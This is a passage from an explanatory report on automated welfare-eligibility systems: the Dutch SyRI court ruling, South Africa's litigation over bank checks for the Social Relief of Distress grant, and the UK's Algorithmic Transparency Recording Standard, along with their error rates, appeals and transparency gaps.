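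The Hague District Court accepted that fraud detection met a "pressing social need", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. But the court concluded that the law did not fairly balance that aim against private life, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and declared that the legislation had no binding effect (the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The authorities had used SyRI in "problem neighbourhoods", and Nazir, in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, stresses the risk of discrimination against poor residents and ethnic minorities there.

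The court did not establish how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged, and nobody outside government could have worked that out without access to the model. The secrecy that prevented the system from being tested was a main reason the court ruled against it.

### South Africa's automated checks on poor applicants

In South Africa, the rules the computer applied were public, and the dispute was about what they measured. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 to help unemployed adults during the pandemic and now pays R370 (about $23) a month. Regulations issued in April 2022 required people to apply online. A program searched government databases for signs of income and checked with banks how much money had entered the applicant's account that month. If the two checks disagreed, the bank result prevailed.

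The limit later became R624 a month. Suppose an unemployed woman receives R400 from a neighbour to buy his medicine and a R300 loan from her sister. The bank check correctly adds the deposits up to R700 and rejects her, even though she has earned nothing.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the rules, and Judge Leonard Twala largely agreed with them in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) interpreted "income" as regular money from work or investments, and "financial support" as regular help that a person has a right to receive. The woman in the example qualifies under these definitions. Twala also found the online-only process irrational because many of the people the grant was meant to help had no smartphone or reliable internet connection. But he accepted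 the form's questions about gifts and other money received, since officials could leave out whatever did not count as income.

The court also struck down the regulations that authorised the automated bank and database checks, according to legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Fasken's *Breaking barriers* (2025) adds that rejected applicants must be able to submit new evidence when they appeal. The regulations had barred new evidence, so a person with an outdated employment record could only ask officials to reconsider the same information. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

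Researchers at the University of Cape Town estimated in 2021 that old unemployment data caused the system to reject 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million of 13 million people. They projected this from the age of the data and the rate at which people change jobs, and did not count wrong decisions. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners in the court appeal cited a database error rate of 33 per cent and said officials had rejected 99 per cent of applicants' appeals. Because applicants could not present new evidence, the high rejection rate does little to show that their appeals were groundless.

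Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Gaffley links the decline to the digital process, but the government cut the income limit from R595 to R350 at the same time, so the figures do not measure how many people lost the grant because of automation alone.

The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of means for a grant on this scale and a protection against fraud and waste. It also argued that the country could not afford more. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but the 2024/25 budget covered only 8 million. Twala replied that safeguards must be reasonable and fair, and that the state may not design them to exclude eligible people to save money. A government that can pay only some of those people could openly set a lower income limit and defend it. If it relies on a faulty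 check instead, the choice to pay fewer people is hidden among individual rejections.

The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury estimated that complying would cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges asked whether online applications unfairly excluded people without phones (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). Paying all 18.3 million people R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year, so the Treasury's figure presumably includes the grant increases that Twala also ordered. By 25 November the court had not given its judgment, and about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

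### What Britain's public records reveal

Litigation is slow, and people can sue only over systems they know about. Britain has tried to disclose its systems in advance through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that the government published in November 2021. A department states who owns the tool, why it uses it, how the output affects decisions, and how people can appeal. It also describes the model, its data, the risks, and any impact assessments.

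The standard became mandatory for central government departments and their associated public bodies in 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The government promised to publish records by the end of that year for every relevant tool its departments had identified by March, and the article reports that it did. By 2026 there were 125 records.

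The 125 published records are real progress, because a journalist or lawyer can now look up a tool without first spending months on information requests. But nobody knows what share of the tools in use they cover, since a department has to identify a tool before it can publish a record. The promise for 2025 did not cover the departments' associated bodies. Local councils and police forces are outside the mandatory scheme, so the scheme would not have required records of Bristol's exploitation models or the Offender Management App.

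A record also describes a tool in general and does not notify people whom the tool has scored. It may not contain the full rules, which Australia's Robodebt inquiry wanted agencies to publish. The OECD article argues that openness can prevent scandals and improve trust, but gives no example of a record that led an agency to correct a decision or withdraw a tool. So far, there is evidence that the standard gets agencies to disclose information about their tools, but not that this improves their decisions.

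Officials say they limit what they publish mainly for security reasons, because technical details could help someone attack or deceive a system. This can justify withholding source code or the exact signs of fraud that a program looks for. It is a poor reason to withhold how often a tool is wrong, how often staff override it and how many appeals succeed, since departments could add those figures to each record with little risk to security.
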